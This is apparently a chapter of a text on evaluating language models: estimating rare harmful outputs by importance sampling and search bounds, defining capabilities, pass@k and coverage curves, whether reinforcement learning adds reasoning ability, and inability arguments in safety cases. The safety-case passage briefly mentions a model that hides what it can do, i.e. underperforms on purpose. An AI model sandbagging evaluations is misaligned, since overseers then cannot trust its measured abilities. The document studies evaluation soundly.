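Let $P(y)$ be the probability that the chatbot gives answer $y$ to a certain prompt, and let $h(y)$ be 1 if the judge marks the answer as harmful and 0 if not. The elicitation probability is the sum of $P(y)h(y)$ over all answers. If $Q(y)$ is the probability of the same answer under the proposal, multiplying and dividing by $Q(y)$ changes nothing:

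$$p = \sum_y P(y)\,h(y) = \sum_y Q(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\,h(y)$$

The right-hand side is the average of $h(y)P(y)/Q(y)$ over answers drawn from the proposal. To estimate this average, the evaluator draws $k$ answers from the proposal, gives each harmful one a weight of $P(y)/Q(y)$, adds up the weights and divides by $k$. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the chatbot can.

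Here is a small example, in which each kind of answer stands for a single output.

| Answer | Chatbot | Proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the mixture outright | $9 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.3 | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Suggests it if other products fail | $1 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.1 | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Harmless | Almost 1 | 0.6 | Counts as 0 |

Suppose 1,000 draws from the proposal contain 300 answers of the first kind and 100 of the second. The estimate is

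$$\frac{300 \times 3 \times 10^{-7} + 100 \times 10^{-7}}{1{,}000} = 10^{-7}$$

which is the true elicitation probability of one in ten million. The standard error is about 4% of the estimate. To reach the same precision by sampling from the chatbot itself, the company would need about 5.6 billion answers.

The ideal proposal would produce only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the chatbot does. Every weight would then equal $p$, so a single draw would give $p$ exactly. Building this proposal would require knowing which answers are harmful and how probable each one is, so researchers look for a proposal close to it.

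Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, approach the ideal without a second model. They wanted to know how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is hard to read. They cut a story at a random point, let the model rewrite the rest, and accept or reject the new version by a rule that favours difficult text. After enough repetitions, the stories come from a distribution in which each one's probability is proportional to

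$$e^{-\lambda\phi(y)}\,P(y)$$

where $\phi(y)$ measures how hard the story is to read and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the rule favours difficult text. Since $P(y)$ appears in both distributions, it cancels out of the weights. The weights do depend on some unknown constants, which Dorman and colleagues estimate by combining runs with several values of $\lambda$.

### First tests on very small models

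Wu and Hilton (2024) began this line of work with a simplified problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed random strings of tokens to tiny language models and estimated how often a chosen token would come next. The models used greedy decoding, so the only randomness came from the prompts.

One study tested estimation methods on tokens that came out between once in 100,000 and once in a billion prompts. It established the true rates by running each model about 4.3 billion times, but allowed each method only 65,536 runs. With so few runs, plain sampling would almost never produce the chosen token.

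Two of the four methods used importance sampling. They searched for prompts that raised the token's score, drew more prompts of that kind, and reweighted the results. The other two used *activation extrapolation*, which fits a distribution to the numbers inside the network and estimates the rare event's probability from the distribution's tail. The better of these divides each recorded internal state into two parts and treats the parts as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part then gives $n^2$ combinations from $n$ recorded states. Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both were better than plain sampling.

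Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling depends on finding examples of the rare event, which can be impossible. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its prompt, which is a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding a prompt that produces a given code is infeasible, but if we treat the codes as random, the probability of that code is $2^{-256}$. This estimate depends on knowing that the hash function behaves randomly, so it is an open question whether anything similar works for dangerous advice.

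The ranking of methods also depends on how one scores their errors. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat{p}$, Wu and Hilton used a penalty of

$$\frac{p}{\hat{p}} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat{p}} - 1$$

An estimate ten times too low has a penalty of 6.7, one ten times too high has a penalty of 1.4, and an estimate of zero has an infinite penalty. Many of the estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's results with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. An evaluator with a real model wouldn't know the true probabilities and couldn't make this adjustment.

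Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced the penalty with one that stays finite at zero:

$$\int_{p}^{\hat{p}} \frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily underestimates count. With $\varepsilon$ at zero, setting $\alpha$ to 2 gives Wu and Hilton's penalty, and setting it to 1.5 gives the same penalty to an estimate ten times too low as to one ten times too high.

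They also introduced a method that divides a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It starts with a population of internal states, keeps those that come closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If it keeps one state in ten in each of eight rounds, the estimate is $10^{-8}$.

On Wu and Hilton's test problems, the new method did at least as well as all the others at an $\alpha$ of 1.5. At an $\alpha$ of 2, Wu and Hilton's method of recombining internal states did better, because it tends to overestimate and so avoids the heavier penalty for underestimating. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice should depend on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Overestimates may suit an auditor looking for catastrophic failures better than a company that has to investigate every alarm.

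The importance-sampling methods often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens because their search found no prompt that produced them. These zeros therefore don't measure how rare the tokens are.

### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to whole answers from ordinary chat models. They first measured the problem by brute force, sampling 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests at a temperature of 1. This is the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer:

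| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

None of the requests used tricks to get around the models' safety training. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 would have looked almost equally safe in a test with one greedy answer per request, but under repeated sampling Llama gave a harmful answer at least once to nearly three times as many requests as Phi-4 did.

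For the proposal, Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common. They also blended the altered version with the original, because a proposal that differs too much from the original produces very uneven weights and a noisy estimate. Estimates from 1,000 answers per request generally agreed with brute-force estimates from 10,000. Across all the experiments, which also covered flattery and invented facts, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force.

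The comparison can check only fairly common failures. A failure rate of one in a million would usually produce no failures in 10,000 answers, and Angell and colleagues excluded requests with no harmful answers from the comparison. Yet some of their estimates are far smaller, including one of $5 \times 10^{-12}$ for a request to Phi-4, which no feasible amount of plain sampling could confirm.

The estimate for that request also depends heavily on its wording. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 neutral paraphrases of each request, and one paraphrase of that request raised the estimate for Phi-4 by a factor of 300 million, to $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$. An accurate estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to how the model treats the same question in general.

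Importance sampling can be combined with extreme-value theory. Importance sampling estimates elicitation probabilities for many prompts, without relying on one fixed sentence, and extreme-value theory extends these estimates to new prompts. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of prompts with an elicitation probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is $1 - F(\tau)^n$. Angell and colleagues estimated $F$ from 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases and accurately predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. This was much easier than forecasting for 1,000 times as many prompts. They also appear to have split the paraphrases at random, which would put versions of most requests in both groups.

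### Rare mistakes in easy arithmetic

The evaluator can apply the same reweighting to prompts instead of answers. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied maths problems that models almost always solve. "Five nines" means 99.999% correct, or ten failures in a million.

Researchers used nine word problems with blanks for names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions of each. For every version, they took the most common of several answers as the model's final answer. The remaining failures followed patterns. For example, on a problem that asks how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue, 82% of the failures by the model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7.

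Kim and colleagues used this pattern to build a proposal. They began by filling the blanks evenly. In each of ten rounds, they saw which versions failed and made the values in those versions more common. Each version's weight is its original probability divided by its new one. The evaluator chose both probabilities, so the method doesn't need the model's parameters or token probabilities, and it works on models available only through a company's service.

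For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, this matched the precision of even sampling while using 156 times fewer questions. That was the largest reduction, and many of the others were between one and five times. On the same problem, the reduction almost disappeared when the final answer came from a vote of 4 answers instead of 16, because random slips then made up more of the failures. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method helps little when failures are spread thinly over the prompts.

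The results separate models that look equally good on an ordinary test. On one problem, three models all scored above 99.9%, but their estimated failure rates were 0.025%, 0.033% and 0.061%. All three models are well short of five nines (99.999%) reliability. Where a model made no mistakes, Kim and colleagues instead used a Clopper-Pearson interval over a million trials, which gave an upper limit of 5.3 failures in a million. To save money, they drew each model's answers from a stored pool of 16 to 40 per question, so a mistake too rare to appear in the pool could not affect the results.

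For the household chatbot, the blanks might be the room, the surface and the products already in the cupboard. If nearly all the dangerous answers came from people who mentioned one particular product, the company could discover this and estimate the rate with far fewer questions. If the dangerous answers were spread across all the wordings, it would need almost as many questions as before.

### A lower bound that is certain

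Importance sampling can overestimate the elicitation probability, whereas adding up the probabilities of the harmful answers already found gives a lower bound. Nazeri and colleagues search for such answers efficiently using the tree of possible outputs, in which each branch adds one token.

One approach is to count an answer as harmful once it contains something harmful, whatever follows. When a judge flags the first few tokens of an answer, the probability of that opening can be added to the total, which covers every possible continuation at once. The search prioritises openings that are probable and whose internal activations resemble those of harmful text. If these criteria are poor guides, the search takes longer, but the total is still a valid lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer.

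The judge should flag an opening only if no continuation could make it harmless. "Some people mix bleach with ammonia" shouldn't be flagged, because it could continue with "and end up in hospital" as well as "and it works well". The bound holds with certainty only for the judge, prompt and decoding settings used. In several of the experiments, the judge was a list of three terms.

After generating about 1,000 tokens for one dangerous request to Llama 3.2 3B, the search proved that the elicitation probability was at least $4 \times 10^{-7}$. Plain sampling with the same budget found nothing harmful, and its 95% interval ran from zero to 5.2%. For a request to Phi-4, the lower bound was only $3 \times 10^{-14}$. This shows that the answer is possible, but at that probability it would not be expected to appear even in a billion answers.

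Adding up the probabilities of harmless answers in the same way and subtracting the total from one gives an upper bound, but getting a useful bound is usually impractical. To prove that the rate is below one in ten million, the company would have to account for 99.99999% of the probability, which is usually spread over an enormous number of answers. In the earlier example with two equally probable tokens at each of 100 steps, a billion harmless answers cover less than one part in $10^{21}$ of the probability, so the upper bound would remain almost exactly one.

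The other obstacle is that the dangerous advice may begin at any token after a harmless opening. The evaluator can classify a whole branch of the tree once its opening is harmful, but has to follow every other branch to its end.

A complete search is possible only when the tree of possible answers is small, such as when the model must answer yes or no, or when top-k sampling with $k = 2$ produces ten tokens and so allows at most 1,024 answers. Otherwise, an upper bound requires either random samples or an extra assumption about the unexamined answers. A bound based on random samples holds only with a stated level of confidence.

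### What each method needs and how it fails

| Method | Needs | Gives | Main way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail forecast (Jones and colleagues) | Elicitation probabilities for at least 100 prompts, and a stable tail | Forecast for untried prompts | The tail changes shape |
| Reweighting answers (Angell and colleagues) | Weights, a judge and a good proposal | Estimate for one prompt | The proposal misses a kind of answer |
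| Reweighting prompts (Kim and colleagues) | A known distribution of prompts and a judge | Average rate over those prompts | Failures are scattered, or the search misses a cluster |
| Adding up harmful answers (Nazeri and colleagues) | Token probabilities, a judge and, for their search, weights | Certain lower bound | The bound is far too low to be useful |

The tail changes shape if the worst prompts work for a different reason from the other bad ones. Suppose one wording in a million contains an odd phrase that makes the chatbot give the dangerous advice half the time. A test of 1,000 wordings has a one-in-1,000 chance of including it. If the test misses it, the ten highest scores would be the same as before, and the line would still forecast a highest elicitation probability of about $8 \times 10^{-5}$ for a million wordings. Fitting the line more carefully wouldn't help, because the points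 contain no information about the odd phrase.

A poor proposal can be just as misleading. In the example with a true rate of $10^{-7}$, the chatbot might also give a third kind of dangerous answer, such as one in Welsh, with probability $9 \times 10^{-7}$, which would raise the true rate to $10^{-6}$. If the proposal produces the Welsh answer only once in a million draws, 999 out of 1,000 tests with 1,000 draws each will miss it and give an estimate of about $10^{-7}$, ten times too low. A test that includes it will give an estimate of about $9 \times 10^{-4}$. These estimates average out to the correct rate, but a company that runs one test will almost certainly get a figure that is too low, and the calculated standard error will still be about 4%.

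A common precaution, which Kim and colleagues used, is to take some of the draws from the original distribution. If a tenth of the draws come from it, no weight can exceed ten, so a kind of answer that the proposal misses can't produce a wild estimate when it finally appears. But for a kind that the proposal never produces, 1,000 draws are only about as informative as 100 ordinary samples. If none of them contains such an answer, the rule of three can rule out only rates above 3%, a weaker limit than the company would get by sampling the chatbot 1,000 times.

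Mistakes by the judge also have a larger effect than in an ordinary test. In the example, a harmless answer has a weight of about 1.7, so wrongly flagging one raises the estimate from one in ten million to about one in 600. Fixing this takes little work, since people can reread the few flagged answers that have unusually large weights.

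## When do a model's outputs show what it can and cannot do?

A chatbot's dangerous cleaning advice can hurt someone even if it was a fluke, but a fluke doesn't show that a model has an ability. If a program that prints random tokens happens to reply "57" to "What is 23 + 34?", nobody would say that it can add, even though the right answer is one of its possible outputs.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) use a program called UNIFORM to separate what a model could output from what it is able to do. UNIFORM ignores its prompt and picks every token at random from the whole vocabulary. It could give any answer that the best language model gives, but they think it has very few abilities. They propose, roughly, that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried".

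### What counts as trying?

The quotation marks are there because a language model may have no intentions. For Harding and Sharadin, a model is trying to add if adding is the best explanation of its output. They suggest testing whether the output changes when the evaluator changes something that matters to the sum, such as replacing 23 with 24, and stays the same when the change is irrelevant, such as writing "plus" instead of "+".

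Suppose a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34. The model's reply is correct, but it would also reply 57 to 24 + 34, so it fails the first part of the test. If the user instead tells the model to answer with a random number between 50 and 60, a reply of 57 is correct only by luck. The reply would probably change if the user reworded the question, so the model fails the second part.

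The same idea helps with success that comes from memory or a shortcut. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. He may have memorised the labels of those vases, or the forgeries may happen to be in worse condition. Harding and Sharadin compare him to BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of logical inference. McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 that BERT relied largely on rules of thumb, such as accepting a conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance dropped on examples where those rules gave the wrong answer.

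The full definition requires only that the model succeed reliably under *some* set of background conditions, which include the prompt, the decoding settings and any tools. Failure under one set therefore doesn't refute the claim that the model can do the task, just as Kevin doesn't lose his eye for vases when the light is poor.

A refusal doesn't show that a model lacks an ability either, since a model that refuses hasn't tried. Harding and Sharadin think that training a model on human preferences mostly makes it try harmful tasks less often and leaves its abilities in place. The household chatbot might be able to explain how bleach reacts with ammonia and still never recommend mixing them. The company's rate of dangerous advice measures what the chatbot tends to do, not what it can do.

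The account gives no figure for "reliably", and the right figure may depend on the ability, since even occasional success at a harmful one could be too much. An evaluator who discards every output that wasn't an attempt could explain away all the failures, so it matters that Harding and Sharadin ask evaluators to set the test for trying in advance. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, which leaves almost nothing for the second part of the test to vary.

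A harder case is a model whose training worked so well that no prompt gets it to try. It might still be true that this model would succeed if it tried, but we would probably say that it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest also requiring that a suitable action be practically available to the model. They measure availability by the total probability of the outputs that would carry out the action. So ability does depend on probability, and a probability just above zero is far too low.

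### Solved within k attempts

Much of the published evidence about ability comes from tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that must pass tests. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, this is $1-(1-p)^k$, the same formula as for extracting a memorised passage.

Evaluators don't know $p$. If $c$ of their $n$ attempts were correct, they could use $c/n$ in its place, but the result would be too low on average. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, use an unbiased estimator that they credit to Chen and colleagues:

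$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ attempts chosen at random from the $n$ include no correct one. Each group of $k$ attempts has the same chance of including a correct one as $k$ new attempts would, so the estimate, which averages over all such groups, is right on average. With 200 attempts, one correct answer and $k = 100$, the estimate is 0.5, because a random half of the attempts includes the correct one half the time. Treating $c/n$ as each attempt's chance of success would have given 0.39.

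An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. With one success in 200 attempts, the Clopper-Pearson interval for the success rate per attempt is about 0.013% to 2.75%, so pass@100 could be anywhere between 1% and 94%. If all 200 attempts had been wrong, the estimate would be zero for every $k$, but by the rule of three, pass@100 could still be as high as 78%.

A model can also get a high pass@k by guessing. A program that picks at random from 1,000 equally likely answers, one of which is correct, has a pass@1,000 of $1 - 0.999^{1{,}000}$, or 63%. It has the same chance on every question, including questions that no mathematician can answer. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example from a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. With $2^{13}$ (8,192) attempts, a general-purpose model got every problem right at least once.

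To take reliability into account, they propose *Cover@τ*, the share of problems that a model solves with a probability of at least $\tau$ per attempt. Suppose model A has a 50% chance of solving each problem per attempt, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. Pass@10 is 99.9% for A and still 50% for B, so A looks much better by that measure. But at a $\tau$ of 0.8, Cover@τ is 0% for A and 50% for B.

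If $G(\tau)$ is the cover at threshold $\tau$, Dragoi and colleagues show that

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\, G(\tau)\, d\tau$$

so pass@k is a weighted average of the cover at every threshold. The weights have a mean threshold of $1/(k+1)$. For pass@256 that is about 0.4%, so a high pass@256 mostly shows that a model solves many problems at least once in a few hundred attempts. It shows very little about reliable success, which is what Harding and Sharadin require.

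### Coverage curves

Brown and colleagues found that a model's *coverage*, the share of problems it solves in at least one attempt, usually keeps rising as the number of attempts grows. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the real software bugs in the SWE-bench Lite test with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of programming-contest problems with one attempt at each, and 7.1% with 10,000.

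A correct answer among 10,000 is useful only to someone who can identify it. For code, tests can identify it automatically. On a set of 128 maths problems, the share for which Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts per problem to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to choose a final answer without an answer key, by majority vote or with a second model that scores answers. With the method that improved most over the same increase in attempts, the share of problems answered correctly rose from 40.5% to 41.4%.

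On a single problem, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially because each further attempt multiplies it by the same factor. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noticed that, oddly, the average over many problems falls much more slowly. It approximately follows a power law $k^{-b}$, so each tenfold increase in attempts cuts it by the same factor.

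The explanation is that problems differ in difficulty. Suppose the success rates for a set of problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance of failing $k$ times is then

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\, dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

which is very close to a power law with $b = 1$, even though the failure rate on every individual problem falls exponentially.

| Attempts | Failure on one problem with $p = 0.1$ | Average failure over the whole set |
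|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.0027% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | About $2 \times 10^{-44}$% | 0.1% |

After $k$ attempts, nearly all the remaining failures come from problems with a success rate around $1/k$ or below, because easier problems have usually been solved by then. In this set, the share of problems with such low success rates shrinks in proportion to $1/k$.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that if the density of success rates $p$ near zero is proportional to $p^{b-1}$, the average failure rate after $k$ attempts falls as $k^{-b}$. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. They checked this on Brown and colleagues' data for the Pythia models and 128 maths problems. The failure rate fell exponentially on each problem, and enough problems had very low success rates to produce the power law. In another data set, one model succeeded on every prompt within the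 permitted attempts. Its average failure rate fell faster than any power law, as the theory predicts when there isn't a group of prompts with very low success rates.

The far end of a coverage curve therefore depends on the problems whose success rates are hardest to measure. Schaeffer and colleagues forecast it by fitting a distribution to all the problems' success rates. In simulated data, this cut the error in $b$ roughly tenfold compared with fitting a line to the curve. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, also found that the standard fits do badly with limited data, and they recommend a beta-binomial model.

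Both methods assume that the fitted distribution continues below the lowest rate the sample can detect. Suppose a model fails 10% of the problems in all 1,000 attempts. The sample can't show whether its success rates on those problems are around one in 10,000 or around one in a trillion. If they are around one in 10,000, coverage will soon approach 100%. If they are around one in a trillion, coverage will stay near 90% for any feasible number of attempts.

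### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Coverage curves are central to a dispute about how models learn to reason. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model makes several attempts at each problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the correct attempts more likely. The trained model does much better on its first attempt than the *base model* it started from. It may have gained new abilities, or it may only produce more often what the base model already could.

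Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models, mostly with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with trained versions on maths, programming and problems that include images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models generally overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

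A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American maths contest. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a set of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and the largest tests used 1,024 attempts per problem, enough for a random guesser to get about 19 of the 30 problems right at least once. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On a test of school maths, the base model had at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They then removed the AIME problems that the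 base model could sometimes get right without any reasoning. Among the hardest of the rest, the base model had sound reasoning for 5 of 6 (leaving out one unclear case) and the trained model for 4 of 6. These numbers are small, but guessing clearly doesn't explain all of the base models' success. The programming results also support this, since it is nearly impossible to pass a full set of tests by luck.

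Longer training increased the contrast. The table shows the percentage of problems one base model solved on two maths tests at successive stages of training.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
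| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

By step 450, coverage on the 821 Omni-MATH test problems had fallen by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. At step 150, the two models were nearly level, and the trained one was slightly ahead on MATH500. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, and all six finished slightly above the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts. Their statement that base models consistently overtake trained ones is therefore too strong for their data. The curves are also noisiest at their right-hand end, because with 256 samples and $k = 256$, the estimator can only return one or zero for each problem, depending on whether any attempt was correct.

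Yue and colleagues also claim that the trained models' reasoning already exists in the base models' output distributions. Under plain sampling, every text has some probability, so the claim has to be about how probable the reasoning is. They support it with *perplexity*, which measures how unpredictable a text's tokens are to a model, on average. On two AIME problems, the base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers was about as low as on the more predictable of its own answers.

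A single very unlikely token hardly changes the average for a long answer, though, so an answer can look typical even if the base model would almost never take one of its crucial steps. The correct answers that the base models gave within a few hundred attempts are much better evidence.

According to Dragoi and colleagues, Wen and colleagues (2025) replied to Yue and colleagues by arguing that the apparent loss of ability comes from using pass@k as the measure. They proposed counting an attempt as a success only if its reasoning and final answer are both correct. Dragoi and colleagues make a related argument using reliability thresholds. On five kinds of maths problem that differed from the training problems, the base model solved only 1.1% of the problems at least 80% of the time. Training with a standard method raised this to 12.0%, and training with a method designed to preserve variety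 in the model's answers raised it to 23.3%. Dragoi and colleagues add that later studies using coverage curves found that reinforcement learning expands coverage in some domains and shrinks it in others.

In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) proposes a mechanism for the losses. Training typically draws a small group of attempts at each problem, often eight. If all of them are wrong, there is nothing to reward. For a problem that the base model solves 1% of the time, 92% of such groups contain no correct answer. Training on easier problems also makes the model's answers less varied, so the rare correct solution may disappear before training ever rewards it. Small samples can miss correct solutions during training, just as they can cause the company's testers to miss an answer that the chatbot does give.

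With unlimited samples this wouldn't happen. In Zhou's simplified model, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a constant $e^\beta$, so a success rate of $w$ becomes

$$\frac{w e^{\beta}}{w e^{\beta} + 1 - w}$$

If the constant is 100, a success rate of 1% rises to about 50%, and no rate above zero ever falls.

Zhou predicts that the losses will fall mostly on problems that the base model solves between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. To test this, Zhou changed the training so that if the base model failed a problem on all eight attempts, the program kept the model close to its original behaviour on that problem. Across three training runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, the changed training did better than ordinary training both on the first attempt and at high numbers of attempts. Ordinary training lost these borderline problems, as predicted. This is a workshop paper about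 one small model, but it suggests that the shrinkage comes from how training samples its attempts, and that trainers can avoid at least some of it.

Zhou claims only to preserve solutions the base model already had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a bolder claim in its title, that training on a planned sequence of problems (a curriculum) can take a model beyond what its base model can do. Zhou's mechanism suggests one way this could work. Practice on easier problems might raise the success rate on harder ones until groups of eight answers start to include correct ones.

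Part of the disagreement is about what "ability" means. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 250 attempts and a trained model solves it nine times in ten. The base model has a 64% chance of solving it within 256 attempts, so both models would probably count as able to solve it on a coverage curve. By Harding and Sharadin's standard, only the trained model succeeds reliably under those conditions. They accept that if a little further training brings out an ability, this is indirect evidence that the model already had it, because a better prompt might have done the same. The amount of training needed is therefore an important part of the evidence.

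I think Yue and colleagues' results show only that, in the models they tested, most of the first-attempt improvement from reinforcement learning came from problems the base model could already solve within a few hundred attempts. The results don't rule out reinforcement learning adding abilities, and Yue and colleagues restrict their conclusion to current methods. The conclusion also doesn't apply to every kind of further training. They tested a small model trained by *distillation*, which uses worked solutions from a stronger model, and its coverage was well above the base model's at every number of attempts.

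### Why inability is harder to show

On Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model has an ability if it succeeds reliably under *some* conditions. An evaluator can therefore show that a model has the ability by finding one good prompt and collecting enough successes with it. To show that a model lacks the ability, the evaluator has to rule out reliable success under *every* set of conditions, including prompts that nobody has written yet.

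Kaur calculates that if a test procedure wrongly reports a success with probability $\varepsilon$, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model can produce the output by about $1/\varepsilon$, or 20 if $\varepsilon$ is 5%.

A few successes can be informative when a model could not have succeeded by guessing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that a model completed a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks, in 3 of 10 attempts. The range requires a long series of steps that a model could not get through by luck, so the result shows that the model could complete it under the test conditions. How reliably it could do so is much less certain. The 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, so an attacker who wanted a 95% chance of at least one success might need anywhere from 3 to 44 attempts.

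If the model had failed all 10 attempts to complete the range, that would have been poor evidence that it couldn't do so. A model with a true success rate of 7% would fail all 10 about half the time.

A larger number of failed attempts is stronger evidence that a model cannot do a task. Brown and colleagues gave eight Pythia models 10,000 attempts at each of a set of programming-contest problems, and none of the models solved any of them. With 95% confidence, each model's success rate on each problem was therefore below about 0.03% under the prompt and settings they used. They suspect that the models had seen too little code in training.

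Sometimes a model appears to fail a problem because the test contains an error. In the same study, Llama-3-70B-Instruct never reached full coverage on a set of school maths problems. The recorded answer to one of them was wrong, so grading would have marked a correct solution as a failure however often the model produced it.

A success by a different model doesn't refute a claim that a model can't do something either. Gemma-2B solved some of the programming problems that defeated Pythia, which shows that those problems were solvable, but not that Pythia could solve them. The same applies to models from different years. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated which problems in FrontierMath, its set of very hard maths problems, were within reach of the models of the time. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier. That score can't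 refute Epoch's estimate, which was about the models of 2025. To test the estimate, someone would have to give those older models more attempts or better tools and see whether they solve problems that Epoch had judged out of reach. They would also need to use the edition Epoch corrected in June 2026, since an error in the answer key can make a solvable problem look impossible.

### Arguing that a model is unable

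Companies sometimes report only that they can't rule out an ability. Reuters reported in August 2026 that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach the "critical" level on the company's scale of cyber risk. On its own, such a statement doesn't imply that the model has the ability, or even that it probably does, because it could also be true of a weak model that nobody had tested properly. But if a company treats an ability as present until it can rule it out, it needs an argument that the model lacks the ability before it relaxes its precautions.

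A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can include an *inability argument*, which holds that the model couldn't cause a particular harm even if someone wanted it to. Suppose a company argues that its model can't break into a well-defended network. Its testers might show that the model fails at an easier task that any such attack would involve, such as finding a known flaw in a small program.

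That failure supports the conclusion only if several conditions hold. The easier task must be necessary for the harder one. Finding a flaw, for example, isn't necessary for an attacker who can trick an employee into revealing a password. The model must have been trying, so refusals don't count, and neither do failures by a model that hides what it can do. The testers must have searched at least as hard as an attacker would for good prompts and tools, and allowed at least as many attempts as an attacker could make.

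Testers can check whether a bad prompt caused a failure by briefly training the model on correct solutions. If the model still fails, the prompt is less likely to be the cause. Success after a lot of training is harder to interpret because the training may have added the ability, as distillation seems to have done in Yue and colleagues' comparison.

It is easy to underestimate how many attempts are needed to show that a model cannot do a task. With one attempt at each fault in SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct failed to fix 84% of them. The same model fixed 56% when it had 250 attempts at each fault and a set of tests to pick out the ones that worked. Anyone who had concluded from the first result that the model could not fix the faults it missed would have been wrong about nearly half of them.

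## Why does going beyond a sample depend on simplicity?

When evaluators say that a model can do something, they usually mean more than that it can do the tasks in the test. Suppose a model correctly answers 10,000 additions, with both numbers drawn at random from 0 to 999. It uses greedy decoding, so each prompt has one answer. The evaluator concludes that the model adds. But the same answers fit equally well with a model that adds unless the first number is 4,817, in which case it answers 0.

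This is *underdetermination*, in which many incompatible hypotheses fit the same finite set of observations. Both descriptions imply that all 10,000 answers would be right, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the test leaves their odds unchanged. An evaluator who finds the plain description far more credible after the test must already have favored it just as strongly.

The test does give evidence against some exceptions. If the model went wrong whenever the first number was 17, 10,000 random sums would almost certainly have revealed it. By the rule of three, the test also implies that the model gets at most about 300 of the million possible sums of numbers below 1,000 wrong. This estimate relies on random sampling, not on simplicity. But the sample could not have included 4,817, so it provides no such limit on errors there.

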